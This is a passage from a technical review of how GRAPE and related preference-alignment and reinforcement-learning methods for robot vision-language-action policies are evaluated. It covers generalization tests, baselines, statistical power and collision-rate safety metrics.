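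Gao and colleagues concentrate on *atomic* changes, which alter one thing at a time, so that a fall in the success rate has a clear cause. GRAPE's robot test of new wording isn't atomic, because all four instructions also name an object that doesn't occur in the in-domain tasks. One of these objects, a grape, also appears in a test with ordinary wording, which allows a rough comparison. Told to "pick up" the grape and put it in the black bowl, against a distracting background, the base policy succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and GRAPE in 6. Told to "lift" the grape and place it in the same bowl, the base policy succeeded in none of 10 and GRAPE in 2. The combined success rate was 11 of 20 with "pick up" and 2 of 20 with "lift", a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The change of verb may have caused the drop, although the trials could also have differed in other ways.

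The simulated wording test is cleaner because it rephrases the in-domain tasks without changing the scenes. Rephrasing did not lower the base policy's success rate, which was 27.5% with the original wording and 28% with the new wording. Three of the four new instructions only swap a verb or a preposition. The fourth replaces "carrot" with "vegetable", but the scene contains only a carrot and a plate, so a policy could pick up the right object without interpreting the word. A harder test from the taxonomy puts a carrot and a knife in the same scene and changes which one the instruction names. In more than 1,600 real trials covering 14 of the taxonomy's axes, Gao and colleagues found that openly available VLA models often performed poorly under semantic changes, even though their training had included text from the internet.

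The other simulated changes didn't make the tasks harder for the base policy either. It succeeded in 29% of trials with the ordinary carrot and spoon, 29.5% with altered sizes and shapes, and 32.7% with the cans. These tests therefore can't show whether alignment helps a policy cope with difficult changes, and GRAPE's gains on them look much like a second measurement of its in-domain gain.

On the real robot, the base policy's success rate fell from 45% on in-domain tasks to 30% on unseen ones, and GRAPE's fell from 67.5% to 48%. Both policies kept roughly 70% of their in-domain success. GRAPE succeeded more often on the unseen tasks but showed no sign of being less sensitive to changes in the task. Someone who wants a working robot may care only about the higher success rate. But Zhang and colleagues call this benefit "generalizability", which suggests the stronger claim that the policy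 is better at transferring what it has learned.

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compares SFT with reinforcement learning on pick-and-place tasks. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from rewards for its own attempts. The visual tests use unseen tables and textures, the semantic tests use unseen objects, new receptacles and varied phrasing, and the execution tests cover the movement itself. Reinforcement learning did better on the semantic and execution tests and about equally well on the visual ones, a difference that a single average over "unseen" tasks would hide.

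The study is also relevant to preference alignment because it favours PPO over DPO. PPO is a reinforcement-learning method that keeps collecting fresh attempts as the policy changes, so a fair test has to withhold the new objects from those attempts as well as from the demonstrations.

### Counting objects instead of trials

For a claim that a policy handles new objects better, the sample size is the number of objects tested. Repeated trials with one can of Coke show how well the policy handles that can, but they provide almost no information about a can of Sprite and even less about a banana.

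GRAPE's simulated test of new objects appears to have 150 trials per policy, but it uses only three objects, all soft-drink cans. Success fell from 38% to 32% on the Coke can but rose from 38% to 50% on the Pepsi can and from 22% to 40% on the Sprite can, an average gain of 8 points. A t-test that treats the three cans as a sample of possible objects gives a 95% interval of −23 to 39 points for this gain, much wider than the −3 to 19 points from treating all the trials as independent.

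With *K* objects and *n* trials per object for each policy, the variance of the average gain is roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{K}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{Kn}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two policies' success rates and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true gain from one object to another. Running more trials with the same objects shrinks only the second term. Suppose $\tau$ is 15 points and the success rates are those in GRAPE's test. If a laboratory divides 150 trials per policy among three objects, the margin of error is about 20 points. It falls to 13 points with 15 objects and to 11 with a different object in every trial. The number of trials is the same in each case, although finding or modelling the extra objects takes work.

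GRAPE did better with all four new objects in the robot test, by two or three successes out of ten with each. That is encouraging, but four objects are too few for a significant result on a sign test, as are the four in-domain tasks.

The objects also have to represent the class named in the claim. A test on three cans can support a claim about cans. Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on about 120 real objects, which could support a claim about toy kitchen items in general. The same applies to wording and actions. For example, GRAPE's robot test of new wording has 40 trials per policy but only four instructions.

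### Practice without demonstrations

Even if GRAPE's preference data included many of the test tasks, the result would arguably still be useful, because the robot improved at tasks nobody had demonstrated to it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as adapting a policy to a specific task through either expert demonstrations or interaction with the environment. A demonstration requires an operator to steer the arm through the whole task, whereas for GRAPE's preference data the robot makes five attempts by itself and a program ranks them. Someone still has to reset the objects and make sure that the success check works, but this takes less skill than operating the arm.

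The approach depends on the base policy succeeding occasionally. If its success rate on a new task is *p*, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 83% for a policy with a success rate of 30%, 41% for a rate of 10%, and 10% for a rate of 2%. When all five fail, the ranking can still favour an attempt that got close to the object over one that didn't, but there is no example of the finished task to reinforce. This kind of practice should therefore help most with tasks the policy can already do some of the time.

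Evidence from reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) compares a VLA policy fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to the SFT policy it started from, and finds that the RL policy needs fewer attempts to reach a success. Within a limited number of attempts, the RL policy also reproduces more of the successful behaviours that the SFT policy shows over 256 attempts. At least part of the benefit therefore seems to come from making existing abilities more reliable.

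If the aligned policy did practise the test tasks, GRAPE's results would support the claim that the policy can adapt to a new task, succeeding at it more often after five unassisted attempts. They wouldn't show that the policy had improved on tasks it never tried. It would be natural to report the gain with the number of attempts and the hours of human work.

A laboratory could test for both adaptation and generalization in one experiment by randomly splitting the tasks that have no demonstrations into two groups, collecting preference data on only one group, and testing the policy on both. Improvement on the uncollected group would show generalization, whereas improvement only on the practised tasks would show adaptation. GRAPE's simulated test already has 15 tasks outside the in-domain set, so this would have required no additional test trials. Variants of the same object would have to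 stay together, because a policy that has practised with a half-size carrot has also learned something about a carrot with a wider collision box.

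## What the aligned policy is compared with

An aligned policy can outperform its base policy for reasons that have little to do with preferences. Besides changing the loss, the developers have trained the network for longer, added new attempts at the tasks, and labelled which attempts succeeded. Any of these three could raise the success rate without a comparison between good and bad behaviour. Comparing the aligned policy with the base policy is enough to show whether it works better, but a developer deciding which part of the procedure to copy needs other baselines.

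### One baseline for each explanation

A baseline isolates one ingredient if it shares the others with the aligned policy.

| Baseline | What it shares with the aligned policy | What could explain a remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Continued SFT on the original demonstrations | Number of updates | New attempts, success labels, preference loss |
| Filtered imitation, which is SFT on the successful new attempts | Updates, successful attempts | Failed attempts and the loss that uses them |
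| SFT on the same human corrections | Updates, corrections | The robot's recorded mistakes and the loss that uses them |
| Another preference loss on the same pairs | Updates, attempts, rankings | The form of the loss |
| Reinforcement learning with the same number of trials | Base policy, trial budget | How each method uses its trials |

Filtered imitation is the most informative of these for a method like GRAPE, as the mathematics of the loss shows. In each update, GRAPE's loss moves the network in the direction

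$$-\nabla_\theta L=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\zeta_w)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\zeta_l)\big]$$

where $\zeta_w$ and $\zeta_l$ are the better and the worse attempt, and $\Delta=\log\rho(\zeta_w)-\log\rho(\zeta_l)$ measures how far training has already separated them. The first term in the brackets is exactly what SFT on the better attempt would do. Filtered imitation keeps that term and drops the other, so a remaining gap shows what the failed attempts add. It also drops the factor in front, which shrinks as the two attempts separate and so slows training down. A fair test should therefore try several training lengths for filtered imitation.

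Papers on other ways of improving VLA models also use this baseline, but they set it up differently. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) changes a policy's internal activations while the robot is running. Its baseline fine-tunes a separate network for each task on the successes from the same 30 attempts per task, which gives the baseline an advantage. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) repeats the procedure for 20 rounds of 20 attempts, adding each round's successes to a training set that retains the original demonstrations. A policy that improves in early rounds produces more successes in later ones, so 400 attempts spread over 20 rounds can be a much stronger baseline than 400 attempts from the original policy.

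Filtered imitation throws away whole attempts, including failed ones that went well until the last moment. Preference methods can avoid this by comparing short segments. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) scores each segment by how much progress it makes along the path of an expert demonstration, so a good grasp in a failed attempt can still be preferred. The paper reports that this beats standard SFT baselines. But the segments come from the expert demonstrations as well as the robot's own attempts, so an imitation baseline needs to train on both. Ideally, the comparison would also include a version that imitates only the high-progress segments.

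An experiment on self-driving cars suggests that adding a preference loss to imitation can improve results. In *VL-DPO* (2026), a model trained with the preference loss alone scored 7.44 on a measure based on human preferences. Adding imitation of the trajectory that people preferred most raised the score to 8.16, which was also higher than the score for imitation alone. Imitation uses only the best trajectory in each scene, while the preference loss uses up to 11 comparisons. However, driving data differ from robot-arm data, and a high score for a planned trajectory doesn't show that a robot would complete a task.

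### GRAPE's comparisons in simulation

Zhang and colleagues compare GRAPE with the base policy, and in Simpler-Env they also compare it with OpenVLA-DPO and a version of GRAPE trained on random pairs of a success and a failure.

| Policy | Training after SFT | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-SFT (base policy) | None | 29.54% |
| OpenVLA-DPO | Preferences between single steps | 33.73% |
| Random pairs | GRAPE's loss on a random success and a random failure | 34.63% |
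| GRAPE | GRAPE's loss on the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts | 43.11% |

Assuming 50 trials per task, both alternatives did slightly better than the base policy (p = 0.04 for OpenVLA-DPO and 0.015 for random pairs). GRAPE's lead over each alternative is much too large to be explained by chance variation between trials (p < 0.001). As on the real robot, GRAPE beats OpenVLA-DPO overall, but its lead varies across tasks. Of its 87 extra successes, 40 come from the six carrot tasks and only 11 from the six spoon tasks.

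Extra training, new attempts and knowledge of which attempts succeeded are unlikely to explain most of GRAPE's 13.6-point gain, because random pairs involve all three and produced only about 5 points. Long additional training is also unlikely to be the cause, because GRAPE's preference stage is short. Zhang and colleagues pass once through the preference data in batches of 16. Even if a batch means 16 single steps, 80 simulated attempts of about 73 steps each would give fewer than 400 updates.

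The random-pairs version may have had less data because it needs at least one success and one failure per task. At the base policy's success rate, about one task in six would have no success in five attempts. Such tasks would yield no pairs, but the full ranking can still use them. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many pairs each version used or how OpenVLA-DPO got its single-step preferences, so differences in data may partly explain the different results.

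There is also a puzzle in the ranking formula. With the weights that Zhang and colleagues report, an attempt's score is

$$R=0.01\,R_{\text{self}}+0.01\,R_{\text{ext}}+2\,I_{\text{success}}$$

$R_{\text{self}}$ is the policy's log-probability of the attempt, $R_{\text{ext}}$ summarizes the costs of the attempt's stages, and $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 for a success. The paper defines $R_{\text{ext}}$ as a product of terms $e^{-\text{cost}}$. All its example costs are zero or positive, so $R_{\text{ext}}$ can't exceed 1 and adds at most 0.01 to the score, while success adds 2. The costs could therefore change the ranking only when two attempts are almost tied. Yet removing them lowered the success rate from 43.1% to 36.8%, a drop that chance variation across trials is unlikely to explain (p = 0.006).

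Perhaps the team's software scales the costs differently from the published formula. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' statement that the weights make the three signals contribute comparably. If not, much of the drop probably comes from differences between training runs, and GRAPE's 8.5-point lead over random pairs could have the same cause. The paper reports no repeated training runs to test this.

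GRAPE does not compare its policy with filtered imitation, which trains a policy to copy only good attempts. The comparison is missing from both versions of the ranking experiment and from the baselines in simulation and on the real robot. Copying good attempts could therefore account for most of the reported gains. This is a serious possibility in Simpler-Env, where the base policy learned from only 100 attempts by Octo. At a 29% success rate, the 80 new attempts would contain about 23 successes, adding nearly a quarter to the original 100. The explanation is less convincing on the real robot, where the preference data seem to include at most 15 winning attempts, compared with 320 demonstrations for the base policy.

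The team could test this without collecting new data by fine-tuning the base policy on only the winning attempts in GRAPE's pairs and running the usual test. Using the winners matters because they may be better examples to copy than successes chosen at random. $R_{\text{self}}$ adds up a log-probability for every action, so longer attempts tend to score lower, and the winners are likely to be short, confident successes.

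Zhang and colleagues report that GRAPE outperforms OpenVLA-DPO by an average of 33.14% across the two simulators, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. The relative gain calculated from the Simpler-Env averages is 27.8%. If the reported figure is a simple average of two relative gains, the gain on LIBERO must be about 38%. GRAPE's success rate there is near 80%, so OpenVLA-DPO's would be below 60%, far worse than the base policy's. Either training on single-step preferences made the policy much worse on LIBERO, or the team calculated the figure in another way.

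### Imitating the same human corrections

HAPO's evaluation includes the imitation baselines that GRAPE's lacks. In HAPO, human takeovers produce both corrections to copy and mistakes to avoid. Xia and colleagues started with OpenVLA fine-tuned on 300 expert demonstrations for four tasks in RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. They then collected 50 attempts per task with human intervention and used them for training with several methods.

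The two imitation methods are DAgger, which mixes the new attempts with the demonstrations and copies both, and Sirius, which gives more weight to the human corrections. The preference methods include TPO, which is GRAPE's loss, and KTO, which learns from single actions labeled desirable or undesirable.

HAPO builds on KTO by weighting the examples. OpenVLA divides each dimension of an action into 256 bins and treats every bin as a separate token, so its usual loss doesn't distinguish a small error from a large one. HAPO converts the predicted tokens back into actions and measures how far they are from the example actions. It gives more weight to good actions that are far from the policy's prediction and to bad actions that are close to it.

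| Task | Base policy | DAgger | Sirius | DPO | TPO (GRAPE's loss) | KTO | HAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 44% | 42% | 34% | 52% | 54% | 48% | 60% |
| Stack three | 46% | 50% | 52% | 46% | 54% | 52% | 54% |
| Three-piece assembly | 44% | 36% | 34% | 28% | 40% | 46% | 46% |
| Square | 28% | 28% | 38% | 22% | 18% | 32% | 32% |
| Mean | 40.5% | 39.0% | 39.5% | 37.0% | 41.5% | 44.5% | 48.0% |

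The paper prints KTO's mean as 43.5%, but its four success rates average 44.5%.

HAPO beats Sirius, the better of the two new imitation policies, by 8.5 points. Whether chance could explain this gain depends on the number of trials. Xia and colleagues write that they ran "50 trials under three unseen seeds" for each task, which could mean 50 or 150 trials. All 28 success rates in the table are even percentages, which suggests 50, because 50 trials can only produce even percentages and 150 would be very unlikely to produce 28 of them. The 95% interval for the gain is −1 to 18 points with 50 trials per task (p = 0.09) and 3 to 14 points with 150 (p = 0.003).

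The base policy is a stricter comparison than DAgger or Sirius because it also learned by imitation and scored higher than both. HAPO leads it by 7.5 points (p = 0.13 with 50 trials per task). HAPO's 3.5-point lead over KTO isn't significant with either number of trials, so the results don't establish that the weighting helps.

Oddly, neither imitation method improved on the base policy after receiving new human corrections. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the expert demonstrations and the new attempts, combined with the lack of anything to hold the policy near its starting point. Preference losses provide this restraint through the reference copy. So HAPO's advantage may come partly from forgetting less, which doesn't require preferences. The comparison doesn't include imitation with a penalty for drifting from the base policy, which would separate these effects.

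A test on the original tasks supports this explanation. The team fine-tuned a policy with each method on 20 new attempts in altered scenes plus 20 original demonstrations, then tested the policies in the original scenes. The base policy had averaged 39.3% success on the three tasks. DAgger fell to 30.7% and Sirius to 28%, while KTO stayed at 39.3% and HAPO rose to 45.3%. With 50 trials per task, HAPO's lead is significant over DAgger (p = 0.009) but not over the base policy.

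In the altered scenes, HAPO averaged 28.0%, DAgger 22.7% and the base policy 21.3%, but these differences are within sampling error. The training data include attempts made in these scenes, so the results measure adaptation rather than generalization, although Xia and colleagues describe the scenes as novel.

The comparison with DPO is also not very direct. DPO needs matched pairs of actions, which the attempts don't contain, so Xia and colleagues made the bad actions by adding random noise to the base policy's predictions. DPO learned to avoid these artificial errors, while HAPO learned from the robot's real ones. DPO's 37.0% is therefore weak evidence of how it would do if trained on those real errors.

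TPO is closer to a fair test of GRAPE's loss, and it gained only one point on average over the base policy, with gains of 8 to 10 points on two tasks and losses of 4 to 10 on the other two. But the team selected good and bad examples by when the person intervened, without using GRAPE's full ranking. That ranking made a large difference in Zhang and colleagues' own experiment.

The comparison with plain imitation gives stronger evidence on the real robot. The task is to pick up a square piece and fit it onto a stick. Each policy had 20 trials in the normal scene and 20 in each of three altered ones.

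| Method | Normal | Stick moved | New background | New stick colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 13 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 25 of 80 |
| DAgger | 13 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 22 of 80 |
| TPO (GRAPE's loss) | 15 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 36 of 80 |
| HAPO | 17 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 45 of 80 |

In the normal scene, HAPO's lead over DAgger could easily be due to chance (Fisher's test, p = 0.27). Over all 80 trials, chance is a very unlikely explanation (p < 0.001), provided that the trials were independent and nothing else changed between policies. HAPO's lead over TPO is not significant (p = 0.16). HAPO also did better than DAgger across two further robot tasks, hanging an object and putting one in place. If each task again had 20 trials per policy, HAPO succeeded in 38 of 40 trials and DAgger in 30 (p = 0.025).

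Xia and colleagues also updated HAPO after every 20 attempts and compared it with an imitation policy given the same number of expert demonstrations. HAPO improved more, and its need for human help fell. This is a demanding comparison because a full demonstration normally takes an operator more effort than an occasional correction.

### How much data the baseline should get

Imitation policies usually improve with more demonstrations, so a base policy trained on very few can make almost any additional method look useful. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* addressed this by training OpenVLA on increasingly large sets of up to 64,000 demonstrations. Success levelled off at about 16,000, and the paper used the policy trained on that many as the baseline for reinforcement learning. PPO still did better, with a success rate of 93.8% against 78.1% on the training distribution and 71.4%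 against 45.3% on unseen objects. Because the baseline had already levelled off, more demonstrations of the same kind are unlikely to close the gap.

GRAPE's simulated base policy learned from 100 attempts. Its four tasks are narrower than a test with many objects and table surfaces, so it may need far fewer than 16,000 examples, but Zhang and colleagues don't show whether its success rate had levelled off. Most laboratories couldn't record thousands of demonstrations on a real robot. For real-robot tests, the fair alternative is to give the baseline extra demonstrations that take as much human time to record as the preference data took to collect.

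The same study compares PPO with DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each attempt against the average of a group. All three fine-tuned OpenVLA on a pick-and-place task, with two training seeds per experiment. PPO did best. The DPO version used GRAPE's whole-attempt loss, but ranked attempts only by a simple reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the object and 1 for placing it. This ranking is closer to GRAPE's random success-failure pairs than to its full method. The study suggests such a simple reward makes it hard to tell good attempts from better ones.

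PPO also used far more experience than GRAPE. It took about 400,000 steps to overtake the best SFT policy on unseen objects and tables. At 73 steps per attempt, the average for GRAPE's simulated base policy, that is about 5,500 attempts, compared with GRAPE's 80. The study doesn't report how much data DPO received. Its result is a good reason to include PPO in the comparison when attempts are quick to run, as in a simulator. It doesn't show that PPO would win with 80 attempts, the case that may matter more to a laboratory with a real robot.

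A video model can reduce the number of real attempts that reinforcement learning needs. In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) train such a model to predict what the camera would see after each action, adjust it on a small number of the policy's own attempts, and then train the policy inside it with GRPO. They report better results than methods that train directly on attempts in the real environment. A paper that compares such a method with preference alignment at an equal number of trials should count the attempts made outside the video model and report the amount of computation separately.

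The choice of software framework can affect success rates more than the choice of algorithm. *D-VLA* (2026) trains π0.5, a newer VLA model, from the same SFT checkpoint with PPO and GRPO in three frameworks. The table gives success rates during training.

| Framework | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RLinf-co | 58.8% | 73.7% |
| RL-VLA³ | 63.8% | 80.0% |
| D-VLA | 78.7% | 86.3% |

PPO scores higher than GRPO within each framework, as in the OpenVLA study. But GRPO's score varies by 20 points between frameworks, and GRPO in the best framework scores higher than PPO in the worst. The paper matched the shared settings across frameworks, whereas comparisons between papers are usually less controlled. A baseline taken from someone else's results, or run in less suitable software, can easily produce a gap as large as GRAPE's gain.

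### Stronger base policies

In Simpler-Env and on the real robot, GRAPE improves on a policy that failed in more than half of its in-domain trials. Xia and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether such gains persist when the starting policy is better. They repeated two of their simulated tasks with π0-FAST, which also produces its actions as tokens but predicts several actions at a time.

| Method | OpenVLA, coffee | OpenVLA, stack three | π0-FAST, coffee | π0-FAST, stack three |
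|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 44% | 46% | 68% | 64% |
| DAgger | 42% | 50% | 64% | 66% |
| TPO (GRAPE's loss) | 54% | 54% | 48% | 52% |
| HAPO | 60% | 54% | 76% | 74% |

HAPO raised the average success rate by 12 percentage points when it started from OpenVLA and by 9 when it started from π0-FAST. It removed a similar share of failures in both cases, about 22% and 26% respectively. With 50 trials per task, though, the gain over π0-FAST could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

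GRAPE's loss, by contrast, raised OpenVLA's success rate by 9 points on these tasks and lowered π0-FAST's by 16. Sampling error alone would rarely produce such a large reversal (p = 0.01), but there were no repeated training runs, so one bad run could explain it. The loss itself is also a plausible cause, because it makes every action in a failed attempt less likely. A strong policy's failed attempts consist mostly of good actions followed by one mistake, so the better the base policy, the more useful behaviour the loss would suppress.

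On the real robot, π0-FAST placed the square piece in 85% of trials before alignment, 90% with GRAPE's loss and 95% with HAPO. If there were 20 trials per policy, as in the OpenVLA test, these rates correspond to 17, 18 and 19 successes, which is no evidence of a difference.

By 2026, much of the work on improving VLA models had moved to π0.5. *COAST* and the reinforcement-learning method *OVOGO* (2026) both use it as their base policy and include filtered imitation. Running GRAPE's loss in either setting would test it on a strong base policy and compare it with filtered imitation, the missing baseline.

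### Tuning effort

Developers usually know how to get the best results from their own method and have less reason to spend weeks on competing ones. *TGRPO* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much this can matter. TGRPO fine-tunes OpenVLA by reinforcement learning on the ten tasks of LIBERO's Object suite, where it averaged 91.0%, compared with 86.4% for SFT and 86.6% for PPO.

Chen and colleagues chose two of TGRPO's settings separately for each task, trained it several times per task, and reported the best score. Each test had only 50 trials, so scores vary by luck, and reporting the best one tends to overstate performance. The reported gain over SFT is 4.6 points. If TGRPO had no benefit, taking the best of three runs on every task would still raise the average by about 4 points, and the best of four by about 4.6.

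PPO, by contrast, may have been undertrained. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 10 to 1,000 times smaller than TGRPO's because larger values made training unstable, yet both methods trained for the same duration. This could explain why PPO gained only 0.2 points over SFT, whereas *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* found large gains from PPO with the same model.

*OVOGO* tests the best saved checkpoint for each training method. This favours methods whose checkpoints vary more, unless the checkpoints are chosen using trials separate from the final test. Its filtered-imitation baseline updates only the part of the network that produces actions, while another baseline also updates the vision-language part, so a gap between the two could come from the difference in the number of adjustable parameters.

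Zhang and colleagues chose GRAPE's ranking weights after preliminary experiments and found that five attempts per task worked well. They don't describe any tuning of OpenVLA-DPO. A fairer procedure would try the same number of settings for both methods, choose each method's settings using tasks outside the test, and then retrain each method with several new seeds. In a simulator, this mostly takes computing time. For a comparison on a real robot, a laboratory could do the tuning in simulation and keep its limited robot trials for the final comparison.

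## How safety gains are measured

GRAPE's third headline figure is a 37.44% reduction in the collision rate. Safety is harder to score than success because an instruction specifies the goal but not what the robot should avoid on the way. Evaluators have to decide which contacts are unwanted, how to detect them, and how to score a robot that avoids them by doing nothing.

### Five ways to score one trial

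Suppose a robot arm takes 20 seconds to put a cup on a shelf. On the way, it brushes a bottle for two time steps with a force of 10 newtons (N). It then presses against the shelf for 30 steps with a force of 60 N and leaves the cup in the right place. The table shows how five common measures would score this trial.

| Measure | Definition | Score for this trial |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | Share of trials with at least one unwanted contact | Counts as one collision |
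| Contact frequency | Unwanted contacts per unit of time | 6 per minute |
| Cumulative cost | Number of time steps with a violation | 32 |
| Peak contact force | Largest force during the trial | 60 N |
| Safe-success rate | Share of trials that complete the task without any violation | Not a safe success |

Each measure leaves something out. A collision rate counts a light brush the same as a hard blow, and it rises with the length of the trials. If the chance of an unwanted contact is 1% in every second, about 10% of ten-second trials will include one, compared with 45% of one-minute trials, so a policy that gives up early looks safer. Counting contacts per second removes that advantage but favors policies that move slowly. Cumulative cost gives more weight to a long, gentle touch than to a short, hard one, while peak force does the reverse.

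A policy that never moves gets a perfect score on the first four measures. The next table compares this policy with two others over ten trials each.

| Policy | Successes | Trials with a collision | Successes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Policies A and B have the same success rate and the same collision rate, but A hits something in five of its six successful trials, while B collides mostly in trials it fails. Someone who wants the job done safely should much prefer B, and only the last column shows the difference. A paper therefore has to report how often trials are both successful and safe, as well as the two separate rates.

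### GRAPE's collision rates

Zhang and colleagues trained one version of GRAPE for task completion and another for safety, then compared both with the base policy.

| Policy | Collision rate, robot | Collision rate, simulator | Average steps per trial, robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 53.33% | 66.5% | 142 |
| GRAPE, task completion | 38.60% | 59.5% | 132 |
| GRAPE, safety | 29.84% | 46.0% | 146 |

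The headline is the mean of two relative reductions:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{53.33-29.84}{53.33}+\frac{66.5-46.0}{66.5}\right)=\frac{44.05\%+30.83\%}{2}=37.44\%$$

The collision rate fell by 23.5 percentage points on the robot and 20.5 in simulation. The safety version still collided in nearly half of its simulated trials. Its robot trials were slightly longer than the base policy's, so it didn't avoid collisions by stopping early. The formula may also explain why version 1 of the paper had a higher headline figure, 44.31%. That figure is close to the reduction on the robot alone, so it may exclude the simulation results.

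All three simulated rates are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 trials per policy. If so, trials with a collision fell from 133 to 92. The 95% interval for the reduction is 11 to 30 percentage points (p < 0.0001), so chance is a very unlikely explanation if the trials were independent. The paper doesn't break the collisions down by task. If the 200 trials were 50 on each of four tasks, a single task could account for the entire drop of 41.

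The task-completion version also collided less than the base policy, although its training didn't target safety. Its collision rate was 14.7 points lower on the robot, more than 60% of the safety version's improvement there. In simulation it was 7 points lower, which is within sampling error (p = 0.15). The benefit of the safety objective itself is the gap between the two aligned versions, 8.8 points on the robot and 13.5 in simulation (p = 0.007).

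A policy that succeeds more often may collide less because failed attempts tend to be less safe. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found safety violations in 58% of failed simulated trials and 22% of successful ones. In GRAPE's main simulated test, alignment for task completion raised in-domain success by 15 points. If the same violation rates applied there, that gain alone would lower the collision rate by 0.15 × (58 − 22) = 5.4 points, which is most of the 7-point drop observed. The safety version succeeded in 37% of its simulated trials, about 9 points above the base policy's in-domain rate. The same calculation would explain only about 3 points of its 20.5-point drop in collision rate, so most of that drop probably has another cause.

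Zhang and colleagues don't report how many trials the robot's collision rates are based on. The table shows p-values from Fisher's exact test for three possible numbers of trials per policy. The number of trials with a collision is rounded to a whole number.

| Robot comparison | 30 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy and safety version | 0.12 | 0.002 | below 0.0001 |
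| Base policy and task-completion version | 0.44 | 0.065 | 0.0004 |
| Task-completion and safety versions | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

With 30 trials per policy, the robot results wouldn't establish any difference between the policies. With 100, they would establish that the safety version collides less than the base policy, but not that the safety objective added anything beyond ordinary alignment. The percentages aren't enough to determine how many trials were run. No whole-number count out of fewer than 124 trials, or out of the 300 in the main robot test, gives a rate of 29.84%. That rate may be an average of group averages, which is how version 1 calculated its success rates on the robot.

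The published rates also don't show how often the robot succeeded without a collision. In simulation, the safety version succeeded in 37% of trials and avoided collisions in 54%, so it could have done both in anywhere from 0% to 37% of trials. On the robot, it succeeded in 54.31% of trials and avoided collisions in 70.16%, which gives a range of 24% to 54%. Zhang and colleagues presumably had the outcome of each trial, so they could have reported this figure without running more trials.

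### The rules behind the safety rankings

GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the cost functions that GRAPE uses to rank attempts. The paper prints the collision costs for putting a grape in a black bowl:

- While grasping, the cost is 0 if the gripper is above the grape and 1 otherwise.
- While moving, the cost for each obstacle is 0.1 minus its distance from the gripper, or 0 if the distance is more than 0.1.
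- While releasing, the cost is 0 if the gripper is above the bowl and 1 otherwise.

None of these rules detects contact. They reduce the gripper and each obstacle to single points and ignore the rest of the arm. If the distances are in metres and the bottle's tracked point is halfway up, the gripper could knock the top of a 25 cm bottle without penalty. The "above" rules compare the second of three coordinates. In most robot coordinate systems the third coordinate is height, so unless the team used a different convention, these rules check whether the gripper is to one side of the grape, not above it.

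GPT-4o's prompt may explain some of this. Its worked example is putting a carrot on a plate, with no obstacle in the scene. The "collision constraints" it lists are to approach from above and to keep the carrot aligned above the plate. These are sensible, but a robot arm can satisfy both and still hit something.

The weights are a larger problem because, at their published values, success adds 2 to an attempt's score while the costs can change it by at most 0.01. Hitting an obstacle changes it even less. GRAPE subtracts an adjustable tolerance from each cost and multiplies the result by a factor. With a tolerance of 0 and a factor of 1, moving the gripper through an obstacle's tracked point produces a cost of 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.00095.

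Even between two successful attempts, the policy's log-probability usually outweighs such a small difference. An attempt that hits the obstacle ranks above one that avoids it if the first is just 10% more probable under the policy. Over dozens of actions, probabilities normally differ by far more than that.

Zhang and colleagues write that they produced the safety version by lowering the tolerance for collision costs. At the stated weights, this can't have made much difference. Either the safety run used other weights, or the gap between the two aligned versions came from costs being scaled differently in the software or from chance differences between training runs, as already suggested for the ranking experiment.

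It is also unclear whether the test measured collisions independently of these rules. Zhang and colleagues say the aim was to minimize collisions between the robot and objects, but they don't explain how they detected collisions. The appendix they cite for the set-up doesn't describe a safety test. A program can read contacts from the physics engine in a simulator, but on the robot, someone could have judged them by eye, from video or with the geometric rules.

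The missing definition of a collision matters more because the rates are high. If the simulated test used the original four tasks, as version 1 suggests, the scenes contained no separate obstacles, only task objects such as a carrot and the plate it belongs on. A collision in two thirds of trials would then mean touching the table, the plate or the carrot in the wrong way. If the test applied the same rules as the ranking, a "collision" might mean only that the gripper approached from the side. The reduction would then still show that training changed how the robot moves, but not that it hits fewer things.

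### Setting a limit on violations

Zhang and colleagues add success and safety together in a single score, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. *Constrained reinforcement learning* instead sets a limit on violations and looks for the most successful policy within it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, apply this to a simulated robot with wheels and an arm. In symbols, training seeks

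$$\max_\theta J_r(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\theta)\le b_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_{c_i}$ is the expected total cost of violating rule *i*, and $b_i$ is the budget for that cost. In practice, the algorithm subtracts each cost from the reward with a weight and adjusts the weights during training. A rule that the policy breaks too often gets a larger weight, so nobody has to guess the right balance between success and safety in advance.

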